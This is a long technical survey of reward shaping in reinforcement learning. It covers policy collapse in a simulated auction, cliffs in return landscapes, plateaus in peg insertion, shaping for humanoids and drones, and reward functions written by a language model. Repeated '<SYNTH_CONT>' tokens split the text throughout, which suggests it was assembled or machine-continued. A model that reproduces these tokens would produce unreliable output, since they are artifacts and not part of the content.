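The distances in these experiments came from coordinates or a map. When neither is available, an agent can learn a potential from its own random attempts, but the errors are less predictable. Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, collected 10,000 random steps in a MiniGrid world with two rooms and trained a network to predict the reward. They used its predictions as the potential and weakened the shaping as training went on.

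One version of the network predicted only the reward for the next step. It gave high values close to the goal and low values nearly everywhere else, so most of the potential was a plateau. The other version was trained on smoothed rewards, which gave credit to up to 64 steps before the goal. Its predictions rose more gradually, but it also gave high values to a corner of the wrong room.

Hlynsson and Wiskott then used both networks in a larger world with four rooms, where the agent and the goal start in random places. The potential with the plateau led to the shortest successful episodes, and the smoother one did worse. They suspect the smoother potential pushed agents into corners, but they based this on a picture of the predictions and did not test it.

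The advantage also depended on the task. In the original two rooms, shaping with the plateau potential slowed one of the two algorithms tested, and in a small room with lava both potentials slowed that algorithm. If the suspicion about corners is right, a potential that gives the agent no direction in most places can be better than one that sends it the wrong way in a few places.

Designers can also build a potential from a plan by counting the steps the agent has completed. In *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023) studied long tasks with sparse reward where such a plan has gaps or mistakes. They made the potential grow exponentially with each completed step, so that the later steps of a long plan still earn a positive shaping reward.

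Better scaling of the shaping reward does not fix a plan that is missing steps. In a flag-collecting task, a plan that leaves out some flags gives no shaping reward for finding them, and agents with such a plan collected too few flags throughout training. Agents that could add missing flags to the plan as they found them performed about as well within a few hundred episodes as agents that had the correct plan from the start.

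## Experiments with rewards that jump at a threshold

Most of the agents in those mazes got stuck before learning the task. A reward that jumps can also make an agent lose a skill it already has, as Kumar and colleagues found in their simulated auctions. Their learner competes with one rival that always bids 5. The higher bid wins an advertising slot worth 10 to the learner. The learner pays its bid immediately but receives the 10 only at the end of the five-auction episode.

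A bid of 8 therefore makes a profit of 2, a bid of 5.01 makes 4.99, and a bid of 4.99 makes nothing. The profit is highest just above the threshold and zero everywhere below it. The learner can earn at most about 25 in an episode.

### How an improving policy goes over the edge

The policy draws each bid from a normal distribution. In the main experiments its mean starts at 10, where the learner roughly breaks even, and its standard deviation starts at 0.5. Lower bids win just as often and cost less, so learning moves the mean down towards 5. Each update uses a batch of 50 episodes, or 250 bids.

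The table shows what such a batch contains at different means, if the standard deviation stays at 0.5.

| Mean bid | Bids that win | Average wins per batch | Batches with no win | Average profit per auction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 250 | almost none | 3.00 |
| 6 | 97.7% | 244 | almost none | 3.88 |
| 5 | 50% | 125 | almost none | 2.30 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 5.7 | 0.3% | 0.11 |
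| 3.5 | 0.13% | 0.34 | 71% | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.003% | 0.008 | 99% | 0.0002 |

The average profit is highest when the mean is about 5.85. Moving the mean there from 6 raises the profit by about 1%, while overshooting to 4 cuts it by 97%. With exact gradients and small steps, the mean would settle at the peak. Only an oversized step, an unlucky batch or a wrong value estimate could move it down to 3.5.

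Getting back over the threshold is much harder. REINFORCE changes the probability of each sampled action in proportion to the return that followed it, so an action followed by a return of zero has no effect. At a mean of 4, about six winning bids per batch still pull the mean upwards. At 3.5, most batches contain no win and produce no update. At 3, a win would occur about once every 126 batches, in runs that lasted 500 or 1,000 batches. The exact gradient still points back towards the threshold, but the learner can only estimate it from wins. Zero collapse is this loss of informative samples over the course of training, whereas potential collapse happens within one episode.

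A smaller error can ruin a less random policy. If the network shrank the standard deviation to 0.1, the best mean would be about 5.25. A fall to 4.7 would then leave the learner with the same 0.34 wins per batch, so an error of 0.55 would do as much damage as an error of 2.35 did before. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) reports the same tendency in other tasks, where more random policies gave a smoother return landscape.

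### Results by algorithm and learning rate

Kumar and colleagues compared plain REINFORCE, REINFORCE with a baseline, and an actor-critic. The baseline version subtracts a learned estimate of the state's value from each return. The actor-critic scores each bid by its immediate reward plus the critic's estimate of later rewards. They ran each setting for 500 updates with each of three random seeds. A run counts as collapsed if its average episode reward reached 5 but was below 1 over the last 100 updates.

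| Learner | Lowest learning rate | Middle | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE (10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵) | 3 collapsed | 2 collapsed, 1 stayed low | 3 never reached a reward of 1 |
| REINFORCE with baseline (same rates) | 3 collapsed | 2 collapsed, 1 stayed low | 3 never reached a reward of 1 |
| Actor-critic (10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁷) | 3 kept learning | 3 collapsed late | 3 collapsed early |

Collapse is clearest in the actor-critic runs at 10⁻⁸, where all three improved substantially before their reward dropped to near zero and stayed there. The runs at 10⁻⁹ may have been too slow to reach the edge within 500 updates.

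Kumar and colleagues didn't train the same learners on an auction with a gradual threshold, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the jump from that of the learners' tiny networks, which had four hidden layers of four units each.

### Critic errors that reversed the ranking of bids

To find out what the critic contributed, they reran one of the actor-critic runs that had collapsed and saved the networks after 225 updates, shortly before the reward had vanished in the original run. They picked a state with two auctions left and one slot already won, and tried every bid from 0 to 10. They calculated the true values from the auction's rules and 50,000 simulated final bids for each outcome.

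| Current bid | True value | Value implied by the critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just below 5 | about 10 | about 0 |
| Just above 5 | about 15 | about −5 |

A losing bid leaves the learner with the 10 it is owed for the first slot, and a winning bid adds another 10 at a cost of 5. The true value of the future was therefore 10.013 after a loss and about 20 after a win, but the critic estimated 0.00085 after a loss and about 0 after a win. With both estimates near zero, the main difference between winning and losing was the 5 that the learner pays immediately for a win. The updates therefore pushed the policy to bid below the threshold, and smaller updates would only have moved it there more slowly.

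Both the jump and the delayed payment were necessary for this error. If the auction had paid the 10 at the moment of winning, the same useless critic would have valued a winning bid at about 5 and a losing one at 0, which is the right order.

The diagnostic covers a single state in a single run, and the rerun did not reproduce the original exactly. It also can't show that the critic caused the fall. The learner could expect 10.013 after a loss, but 10 of that was for the slot it already had. The last auction added only 0.013 out of a possible 5, so the policy had already almost stopped winning in this state. The critic may have made it stop altogether, or the critic's estimates may have become inaccurate because wins had become rare.

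### What the remedies did

With a standard random initialisation, 23 of 27 runs earned exactly zero throughout because the first bids were all too low. Starting the mean at 10 solved that problem but did not prevent collapses. All the collapses in the first results table happened in runs that started this way.

*Bounded updates* limit how far the network's weights can move. Kumar and colleagues set the learning rate for each update to

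α = √(ε / (‖g‖² + 10⁻¹²)),

where g is the gradient and ‖g‖ is its length. The weights then move by at most √ε, which is 0.001 when ε is 10⁻⁶. Nearly every non-zero gradient also produces a step of about this length, so the rule enlarges small updates as well as shrinking large ones. A batch with a single win moves the policy as far as a batch with 200, which probably helps it to recover. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the protection against overshooting.

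*Smooth outputs* replace the last layer's ReLU activation with softplus. ReLU turns every negative number into zero and passes no gradient for it, so if an update pushes the value for the mean bid below zero, the output can get stuck at zero. Softplus approaches zero gradually and always passes some gradient. Some of the original collapses may therefore have been caused as much by a stuck output as by the auction's threshold.

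The next table shows the number of runs for each treatment. "Sustained" means an average reward of at least 5, far below the maximum, over the last 100 updates. The REINFORCE columns combine runs with and without a baseline.

| Treatment | REINFORCE collapsed (of 18) | REINFORCE sustained | Actor-critic collapsed (of 9) | Actor-critic sustained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
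| Bounded updates | 0 | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Smooth outputs | 0 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 17 | 5 | 4 |

The actor-critic's results look worse in the bottom row than in the second because Kumar and colleagues tried larger steps when they combined the treatments. Smooth outputs alone look safe only because six of the nine actor-critic runs had barely learned anything. In longer runs at ten and a hundred times the highest of those learning rates, all six actor-critic runs with smooth outputs collapsed. Six of nine also collapsed when smooth outputs were combined with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, compared with one of 18 for REINFORCE.

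There is less evidence that the baseline helps. It did not change the outcomes in the first results table. With smooth outputs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it greatly reduced the sudden drops in reward, although the runs without it also kept a high average reward. One reason it can help is that the payment is delayed. Suppose the learner wins only the second auction, with a bid of 5.2. REINFORCE then credits the first two bids with 4.8 each and the three later bids, which all lost, with 10 each, because by then the learner has paid its winning bid but not yet received the payment of 10. A baseline that accounts for slots already won removes this noise, but it no longer helps once a batch contains no wins.

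REINFORCE with a baseline and the actor-critic both train a value network and receive the same reward. The main difference is that REINFORCE uses the actual rewards for the rest of the episode, while the actor-critic uses the actual reward for one step and its value network's estimate of the rest. In these auctions, REINFORCE, with its longer credit horizon, was much more stable once its updates were controlled.

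Bounding the weights does not directly bound the change in the bids, but TRPO and its successor PPO come closer to doing so. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that TRPO limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. PPO removes the incentive to change the probability of a sampled action by more than a set proportion. For normally distributed bids with a fixed standard deviation, a KL limit of 0.01 lets the mean move by at most 0.14 standard deviations per update. Falling from 5.85 to 3.5 would take at least 34 updates, so one bad batch could not cause the fall, but a critic that stayed wrong for long enough could. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing TRPO and PPO but did not test them.

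### What a shaped reward would need to cause the same collapse

The jump in the auction is in the task reward, and the episodes are only five steps long. The same thing would happen with a shaped reward on a long task only if several conditions held.

Learning moves the policy toward the threshold only if the return keeps rising up to that point. Suppose the robot arm carrying a peg is given a small penalty for grip force. Loosening the grip then increases the return until the peg slips. The penalty has the same role as the price in the auction.

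To get stuck, the policy also has to end up where the reward is flat and it rarely samples a good action. Shaping often prevents this. For example, an arm that drops the peg can still earn a reward for moving its gripper back towards it, which gives the policy a way to relearn the grasp. A potential that counts only finished stages gives no such guidance between stages, so a policy that no longer grips firmly enough could stay on the lower level.

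Finally, the jump has to appear in the signal the learner uses. Exact potential-based shaping shifts every discounted return from a given state by the same amount, so a jump in the potential creates no jump in the returns that REINFORCE compares. The jump can still distort the updates of an actor-critic whose critic has not learned to cancel it. Jumps in a progress bonus, by contrast, remain in the return.

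### Measuring the return around a trained policy

Kumar and colleagues knew where the edge was in their task, but in most tasks nobody does. A policy network also has too many weights for anyone to map its whole return landscape, so researchers take a trained network, change its weights slightly in chosen directions, and measure the return of each altered copy.

Sullivan and colleagues usually chose two random directions and evaluated a 31-by-31 grid of networks, simulating at least 200,000 steps for each. They scaled the directions to match the size of each group of weights, since the same change can be large for one group and negligible for another. In a network with thousands of weights, random directions are almost always at right angles to the gradient, so these plots can miss what training will encounter. So they also measured the return along the policy gradient, which they estimated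 from a million steps.

Sullivan and colleagues counted a cliff where the return fell by at least half within the first tenth of that line and the drop was at least a quarter of the full range of returns in the plot. They found cliffs occasionally in almost every environment but do not give a rate. The most extreme ones were in easy tasks such as CartPole.

To check that the cliffs were not just an effect of how they drew the plots, they trained A2C and PPO briefly from 12 checkpoints facing a cliff and 12 others. Across eight settings, A2C's return fell by between 0.3% and 8.5% at the cliffs, while at the other checkpoints it rose in seven of the eight. PPO's return changed by at most 0.4% at either kind of checkpoint, so it avoided the drops but hardly improved elsewhere. Some of the settings were deliberately unsuitable, with learning rates as high as 0.5, so the experiment doesn't show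 how often well-tuned training hits a cliff.

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how often a single update sharply lowers a policy's return. They took 600 policies from different stages of training with PPO, TD3 and SAC on a simulated four-legged robot, and made similar measurements on other tasks. From each policy they made 1,000 separate updates, each with a different batch of data, and ran every updated policy once. The simulator and the policies were deterministic, so any difference in return came from the update. Many policies lost at least half of their usual return after some of these updates, and the worst did so after roughly one in ten. Policies with the same average return could differ greatly in how often this happened.

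Training can recover from a drop like this. Rahn and colleagues also averaged the weights of pairs of policies in varying proportions. When both policies came from the same run, the averaged policies almost never had a very low return, even if the pair was more than 100,000 updates apart. The bad policies therefore seem to be scattered through a large region of good ones, so the next update will often land on a good one. In the auction, by contrast, a policy that crosses the threshold and starts losing has only other losing policies around it.

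### Whether the drops come from the reward or the physics

Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing policies that were each one update away from the same parent policy. Both collected reward at nearly the same rate until the failing one suddenly made a misstep. In Walker2D, a two-legged walking task, the misstep ended the episode. In HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early, the robot got stuck in a position that earned little, although it sometimes recovered. These failures didn't require a jump in the walking reward formula, because the physics turned a small difference in movement into a fall.

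CartPole is a simpler example of the same point. Its reward is the same for every step, so its cliffs must come from how long the episode lasts, and the designer chooses the rule that ends the episode. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) notes that stopping an episode when a simulated humanoid falls makes learning more efficient for many algorithms but adds discontinuities to the return. The task's design can therefore make the return jump even when the reward for each step is smooth.

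The return can be rough without any jump at all. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, study tasks where both the reward and the physics are continuous. Suppose two almost identical starting states lead to paths that separate by a factor of e^λ per step, where λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. Discounting shrinks the importance of each later step by a factor of γ. If the paths separate faster than discounting shrinks the difference, that is, if

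λ > −ln γ,

then the return may have no gradient. At γ = 0.99, a separation of just over 1% per step is enough. At γ = 0.8, it takes 25%.

Beyond this limit, Wang and colleagues can only guarantee that a change of size d in the weights alters the return by at most a constant times d^α, with α = −ln γ/λ. If λ is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, α is about 0.1, so making the weight change a thousand times smaller only halves the bound. This result describes the worst case. For example, a task with a constant reward has a smooth landscape even if its physics is chaotic.

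They tested the idea by adding random noise to a network's weights and measuring how quickly the variation in return shrank as the noise did. For a pendulum, which is not chaotic, it shrank almost exactly as it would on a smooth landscape. For the acrobot, a chaotic double pendulum, the estimated α was 0.43 at γ = 0.9. For a one-legged hopping robot, the return changed almost linearly along the gradient at γ = 0.8 but was completely irregular at γ = 0.99, with the same reward and physics. These networks had random weights, so the test complements the measurements around trained policies. The theory assumes endless episodes. With a fixed number of steps and differentiable physics, the return always has a gradient, though it may be far too steep to use.

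A long credit horizon helps a learner cross a dip in the potential, but in chaotic tasks it makes the return rougher.

None of these studies changed only the reward and then measured the landscape again, so they don't show how many of the drops a differently shaped reward would remove. An imitation experiment suggests that it may remove few of them in walking tasks. Rahn and colleagues trained new networks to copy the actions of existing policies, without using any reward, and measured the copies' returns after one more imitation update. On average, the copies suffered large drops about as often as the originals.

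### How far the learner can avoid the drops

The choice of learning algorithm still affects where in the reward landscape training ends up. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues measured how much random change a trained network tolerates before half of the altered copies stop solving the task (*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, 2026). Networks trained with evolution strategies tolerated the most, and PPO did much worse on the same tasks. An evolution strategy evaluates many randomly altered copies of one network and moves it towards the better ones, so it favours regions where the altered copies also do well. The tasks changed repeatedly during training, which PPO handled badly, so the gap may be smaller on a fixed task.

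Another option is to test each update before keeping it. Rahn and colleagues estimated the average of the worst returns that could follow a further update, and rejected any update that clearly lowered this average. Within 40 updates, the policies were less prone to large drops than those trained in the usual way. When Jabs and colleagues applied the method to PPO, it reduced the spread of returns after an update on three of four walking tasks but increased it by 40% on HalfCheetah. Their own penalty on heavy-tailed value estimates increased the spread on HalfCheetah by 56%.

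*Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (2025) describes a simpler check that compares the return before and after an update, then accepts, rejects or blends the two policies. The check reduced collapses in tasks with frequent rewards but required extra simulation. In the auction, it would catch an update that moved the mean bid from 6 to 3.5. It could not help a policy whose mean bid is already 3, because the return there is practically zero before and after nearly every update.

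Evolution strategies have the same weakness. Nisioti and colleagues repeatedly reversed the order of the actions in two control tasks, and evolution strategies learned only one of the two orders. At each switch, the altered copies of the policy all had nearly the same return, so the returns did not show which copies were better.

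## Robots trained with hand-written stage rewards

Robot arms trained with a reward for each stage of a task more often fail to learn the next skill than lose one they already had, as the bidding agents did. In the peg-insertion task of Minelli and colleagues, the shaped reward adds up terms for approaching the peg, closing the gripper, gaining height and aligning with the socket. PPO most often stalled just before insertion. In some runs it stalled as early as the grasp, because a penalty for knocking the peg over discouraged further approaches.

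### How the arm gets stuck before insertion

Minelli and colleagues describe two problems that make each other worse. Once every attempt ends in the same partial solution, PPO's advantages shrink to noise.

Meanwhile, the policy becomes less random. It draws its joint commands from a normal distribution, and training adjusts both the mean and the standard deviation. Collecting the familiar rewards reliably takes precise movements, so the standard deviation shrinks, even though an entropy bonus rewards randomness. The arm then achieves insertion by chance less often. Without insertions, no new rewards restore the advantages, so nothing stops the standard deviation from shrinking further.

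Suppose insertion needs a command 0.5 above the policy's average. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the arm samples a command at least that high about once in 44 tries, compared with about once in 3.5 million tries when the standard deviation is 0.1.

A larger entropy bonus makes the policy more random throughout the task, so a bonus large enough to help the arm find the socket can also make it fumble a grasp it has already learned.

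This explanation fits the learning curve, which is the only evidence for it. Minelli and colleagues plot the reward but not the advantages or the standard deviation. Many versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size. If theirs does, shrinking advantages would lead to random updates instead of small ones.

### A critic that compares actions in the same state

Minelli and colleagues replaced PPO's critic V(s) with one that estimates Q(s, a), the value of a particular action. In each state, the algorithm samples G = 32 actions from the policy, and their average gives the value of the state:

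V(s) = (1/G) Σ Q(s, aᵢ).

PPO calculates its usual advantage from this V. A second advantage compares the action the arm took with the sampled alternatives:

A_group = Q(s, a) − (1/G) Σ Q(s, aᵢ).

If the critic values a small sideways movement at 0.62 and the 32 alternatives at 0.60 on average, the movement has a group advantage of 0.02. The critic estimates the alternatives' values without the arm ever carrying them out.

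The policy learns from the sum of the two advantages. They often have opposite signs, since one depends on what happened later in the attempt and the other only on the ranking of actions in that state. Comparing with the group's average could then cancel the usual signal, so in practice the algorithm uses the best or worst action in the group instead, depending on the sign of the usual advantage.

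The critic learns to predict a mixture of the rewards the arm collected and its own estimates for later states:

R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)V(s_{t+1}) + λR_{t+1}].

Finally, the standard deviation can't fall below 0.25.

Over five seeds, the modified algorithm left the plateau and learned to insert the peg consistently. With the same limit on the standard deviation, ordinary PPO stayed on the plateau in some runs and in others left it only long after the modified version had finished learning. The limit was also necessary, because without it the 32 sampled actions become nearly identical and the critic has nothing to compare. An earlier version that adapted the amount of randomness to the highest-scoring actions also left the plateau, but unpredictably, because it relied on the critic's estimates for actions unlike those the critic was trained on.

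It is less clear why the new critic helped. Minelli and colleagues argue that a critic that values only states can't show that one action was better than another. But PPO's usual advantage does compare actions, since r + γV(s′) − V(s) is larger when an action leads to a better state. And if every return were equal, the new critic would learn the same value for every action, so it couldn't rank them either.

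Noise may be a better explanation. PPO estimates the value of an action from what followed it in a single attempt, where chance can hide small differences between actions. The new critic generalises from many similar actions, so it can detect these differences. The minimum standard deviation keeps the actions varied enough for the differences to exist. Minelli and colleagues did not test this explanation.

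### Whether the reward caused the plateau

The remedy worked with the stage rewards unchanged, but those rewards could still have contributed to the problem. A flat stretch of reward before insertion might stall a learner with noisy advantage estimates but not one with more precise ones.

A researcher could separate the effects of the reward and the critic by training both versions of PPO with the original reward and with one that rises smoothly as the peg enters the socket. If ordinary PPO succeeded with the smoother reward, changing either the reward or the critic would be enough to prevent the plateau. Minelli and colleagues trained both versions only with the original reward. They also tested only one simulated task and did not compare their critic with other remedies, such as bonuses for visiting new states, so we can't tell from their study how common this problem is or whether their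 solution is the best one.

*FlowDPG* (2026) provides evidence from the other direction, on a different manipulation task. A robot has to open a case, handle a pod, close the case and put it down. The learner adjusts its actions in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate, and the experiment removed parts of the reward:

- Without the reward for progress within a stage, the reward was flat inside each stage and changed only at the transition to the next. The robot's coverage of the stages fell gradually along the sequence, ending at 80%.
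- Without the bonus for completing a stage, the critic barely favoured finishing a stage over hovering near its end, and coverage was 76%.
- Without either, coverage was 60%, lower than for the policy copied from demonstrations that served as the starting point.

In the last of these, the robot often skipped the pod and immediately put the case down. A closed case looks much the same before and after the pod-handling stages, and the remaining reward did not distinguish between them. So changing the learner can overcome a plateau, and removing stage rewards can make the same learner perform worse, but neither study varied both the learner and the stage rewards on one task.

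### A running humanoid

Potential-based shaping barely sped up learning on a simulated humanoid, but it made the reward much easier to tune. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained the robot with PPO to run at a commanded speed and direction. The basic reward combined a term for matching the command with penalties for jerky movements, high torques and falls. They added three shaping terms, which favoured an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs.

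One version gave the robot these terms directly as reward at every step. A second used each term as a potential and rewarded the robot for the change in it. A third had no shaping. The researchers trained each version ten times and compared them on the basic reward alone.

All three versions learned to run within 1,000 updates. The potential-based version reached a slightly higher final return, and did so slightly sooner. Its final return also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for no shaping.

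The robots trained without shaping learned to run with their legs turned inward. This gait probably kept them from falling early in training, but they often fell later in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected the gait, so shaping helped the robots avoid a poor solution even though it hardly changed how fast they learned.

Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potential-based version worked well over a much wider range of weights than the version that added the terms directly. When the terms were added directly with large weights, the robot gave up performance on the basic reward to satisfy them, especially the one for staying upright, since a running body naturally sways and leans.

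Part of the reason may be a change they made to the formula. They found that training with the exact potential-based reward was unstable, so they set γ to 1 in the shaping term but kept 0.99 for the returns. The reward then becomes

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The first part is exact potential-based shaping, and the second is direct shaping at one hundredth of the strength. At ten times its tuned weight, the direct reward for staying upright is up to 50 per step, while the reward for matching the commanded linear velocity is at most 10. In the potential-based version, the corresponding leftover is at most 0.1. The change loses the exact guarantee of potential-based shaping, but the remaining bias is small.

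That bias can matter more in tasks with risky stages. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) warns that rewarding a robot for the undiscounted change in progress makes it prefer a safe, unfinished state. Suppose the potential is 0.8 with the peg above the socket, 1 after insertion and 0.2 if the arm drops the peg. A robot that stays still earns nothing. Dropping the peg and getting it back above the socket 50 steps later earns −0.6 + 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.6, or about −0.24. A successful insertion earns 0.2 plus the task reward of 1, so attempting it is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least about one time in six. With exact shaping, any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile.

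Despite this, designers often leave out the discount factor γ. *Zero-Shot, Safe and Time-Efficient UAV Navigation via Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2026), which trains drones to avoid obstacles, drops it on the grounds that it is almost 1.

### Drones in clutter

Another drone study also used undiscounted progress, but compared two ways of measuring it. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, trained drones with PPO in simulation. For the shortest-path version, they calculated D(x), the length of the shortest route from each position x to the goal around the obstacles, and paid

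k × clip(D(x_{t−1}) − D(x_t), −C, C),

where k is a scaling factor and the clip keeps the reward between −C and C. The comparison reward used straight-line distance. A third version added a safety term, which penalises approaching an obstacle too fast. The table shows success rates in eight unseen scenes, with 50 flights per scene.

| Target speed | Straight-line distance | Shortest path | Shortest path and safety term |
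| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 m/s | 51.75% | 62.25% | 84.50% |
| 5 m/s | 35.00% | 67.75% | 94.00% |
| 7 m/s | 21.25% | 56.25% | 52.25% |
| 9 m/s | 0% | 43.75% | 37.25% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to local optima, such as U-shaped obstacles where a drone must fly away from the goal to get out. But they also say that slow drones are more likely to get trapped because they spend longer near such obstacles, so local optima can't easily explain why the gap is widest at 9 m/s. Collisions may matter more at high speed, but the results do not separate crashes from drones that got stuck.

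Zhang and colleagues also don't state the exact formula for the straight-line reward, or how many times they trained each version. Four hundred flights are enough to measure a trained policy fairly precisely, but not to tell whether the 0% came from the reward or from one bad training run. As with the lava grids, a shortest-path reward has fewer false peaks but also contains information about the map, whereas the drone sees only what its camera shows.

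The safety term helped a lot at low speeds but slightly lowered success at 7 and 9 m/s. Zhang and colleagues limited the term's penalty to −2 per step to keep very large penalties from destabilising the critic. They suggest that at high speed, momentum makes safety so sensitive to small control errors that the drone can't learn to keep a safe distance through a reward alone.

### Rewards written by language models

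Language models can now write stage rewards as code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested this mainly on grid tasks, where an agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. It also used four simulated control tasks. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reward functions, and the agents learned from them using PPO.

One of the most damaging faults was "reward flooding", in which small rewards at every step add up to more than the task reward. In one case, the model gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. With γ = 0.99, walking forward indefinitely yields a discounted return of up to 2, while reaching the goal yields at most 1. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. In other cases, the model made errors about the software, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to have any effect.

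The researchers trained an agent for 500 episodes and applied rules to catch these faults. An average shaped reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggested flooding. A reward below 0.1 with a success rate below 10% suggested that the shaping was too weak. They sent the results and warnings back to the language model, which could revise its code up to three times. They also had a rule for plateaus, but it required more than 1,000 episodes, so it could not apply in these tests.

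The table gives average success rates at the end of training over ten runs.

| Task | Task reward only | Model's first reward | After revision | Written by a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| FetchReach (robot arm) | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |

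Revision helped most in tasks with clear intermediate steps. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no shaping at all.

The table overstates the benefit of the diagnosis, because the revision prompts also contained a general list of common faults. When the researchers removed only the specific warnings, success was still 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. When they removed the list as well, it fell to 68.6% and 11.5%. They then gave three language models the same list from the start and compared their rewards before and after revision on these two tasks. Revision raised the average in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

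The diagnosis could also make the reward worse. Two walking and running tasks had no definition of success, so their success rate was always zero while the reward was high. The flooding rule therefore gave a false warning every time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward.

This study also has some of the clearest evidence that the reward can determine whether PPO learns. The researchers trained agents on each of five reward functions with the same five random seeds. The choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success on DoorKey (95% interval 66% to 100%), but only 7% on Hopper, the one-legged robot (0% to 63%). The Hopper agents mainly needed more training. With the same total number of episodes, agents using the original reward scored 882, compared with 525 for agents with revised rewards.

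### Fading the guidance or learning when to trust it

Designers can also keep an imperfect shaping term and reduce its influence during training. In *AtomicRL* (2026), a robot-manipulation method, the potential combines the number of completed subtasks with progress on the current one. The weight of the shaping reward stays constant at first and then decreases linearly, to zero if the designer wants. Reaching zero removes any bias from the shaping, but a robot that is still stuck then has only the task reward to guide it.

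*Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first trained a drone with a reward based on optimal trajectories, then removed this reward and continued training with a curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks. Combining the two gave a higher stable success rate and shorter flight times than using either alone.

In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) reduced guidance as the reward improved rather than on a fixed schedule. A pretrained model provided the guidance by suggesting robot movements from images and instructions. PPO was penalised when its movements pointed in a different direction from those suggested. The faster the reward improved, the fewer suggestions the algorithm requested, and it switched them off permanently once improvement passed a threshold.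 Across six simulated tasks, including peg insertion, this reduced the practice needed by more than half in several cases.

Like the new critic for peg insertion, this method does not change the reward. Its permanent switch could be a problem for tasks with a late plateau, because a robot that quickly learns to reach and grasp might lose its guidance before it gets stuck at the socket.

Other methods learn how much weight to give the shaping reward. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) trains the agent on r + z(s, a)f(s, a), where r is the task reward, f is the designer's shaping reward and z is a learned weight for each state and action. The policy learns to maximise this sum, while z changes to improve the policy's return on r alone. In principle, a negative weight could correct a shaping reward that encourages the wrong actions. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*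 (2023) also adjusts the reward according to how the resulting policy performs on the task, using an approximation that keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of parameters.

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) compares two policies during training. One learns only from the hand-written reward H. The other maximises (1 + α)J + H, where J is the return on the actual task. If the second policy does worse on the task than the first, α rises to give the task reward more weight, and if it does better, α falls. Both policies learn from the attempts made by either one.

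Lee and colleagues tested their method on 29 simulated robot tasks with carefully designed rewards. It had a 62% chance of beating PPO trained only on the hand-written reward. The advantage was larger with worse rewards. Twelve graduate students each wrote a reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet, and they trained both methods on all twelve rewards. On a scale where 1 is PPO's performance with the original expert reward, their method scored 0.94 and PPO scored 0.44.

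Two of the students' reward functions had the wrong sign, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. Others differed from the expert's mainly in how they weighted the terms. The same reward function could lead to very different results with different learning algorithms, and PPO's score depended heavily on who wrote the reward function.

Potential-based shaping and a scheduled version of fading both scored 0.00 on the students' rewards. Potential-based shaping also did no better than the task reward alone across the 29 tasks, although it had worked well on the humanoid. The humanoid received task reward frequently, whereas the manipulation tasks gave reward only for success.

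Lee and colleagues' choice of potential may also have contributed. They used the hand-written reward h itself, which can depend on the action as well as the state. The shaping terms from any point then sum to −h(s, a), so if h penalises large movements, the shaping favours them. The invariance theorem does not cover this case because it requires a potential that depends only on the state.

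## Potentials learned from demonstrations, video or the agent's own values

A hand-written potential usually requires the exact positions of the objects, but a real robot often has only camera images. Many researchers therefore train a model to estimate the potential Φ from examples. The shaping formula stays the same, but the dips, plateaus and jumps in Φ now come from the training data and the model's errors.

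### Fitting progress through successful attempts

The simplest method labels each moment of a successful attempt with the fraction of the attempt completed, and trains a network to predict that label. Jiang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this for pairs of opposite tasks, such as opening and closing a door. They reverse a successful closing attempt, so that the door goes from closed to open, and label its states with evenly rising values from 0 to 1. The network's output is the potential for the opening task. The network's only input is the door's position, because an arm that pushed the door shut can't always pull it open by reversing its movements.

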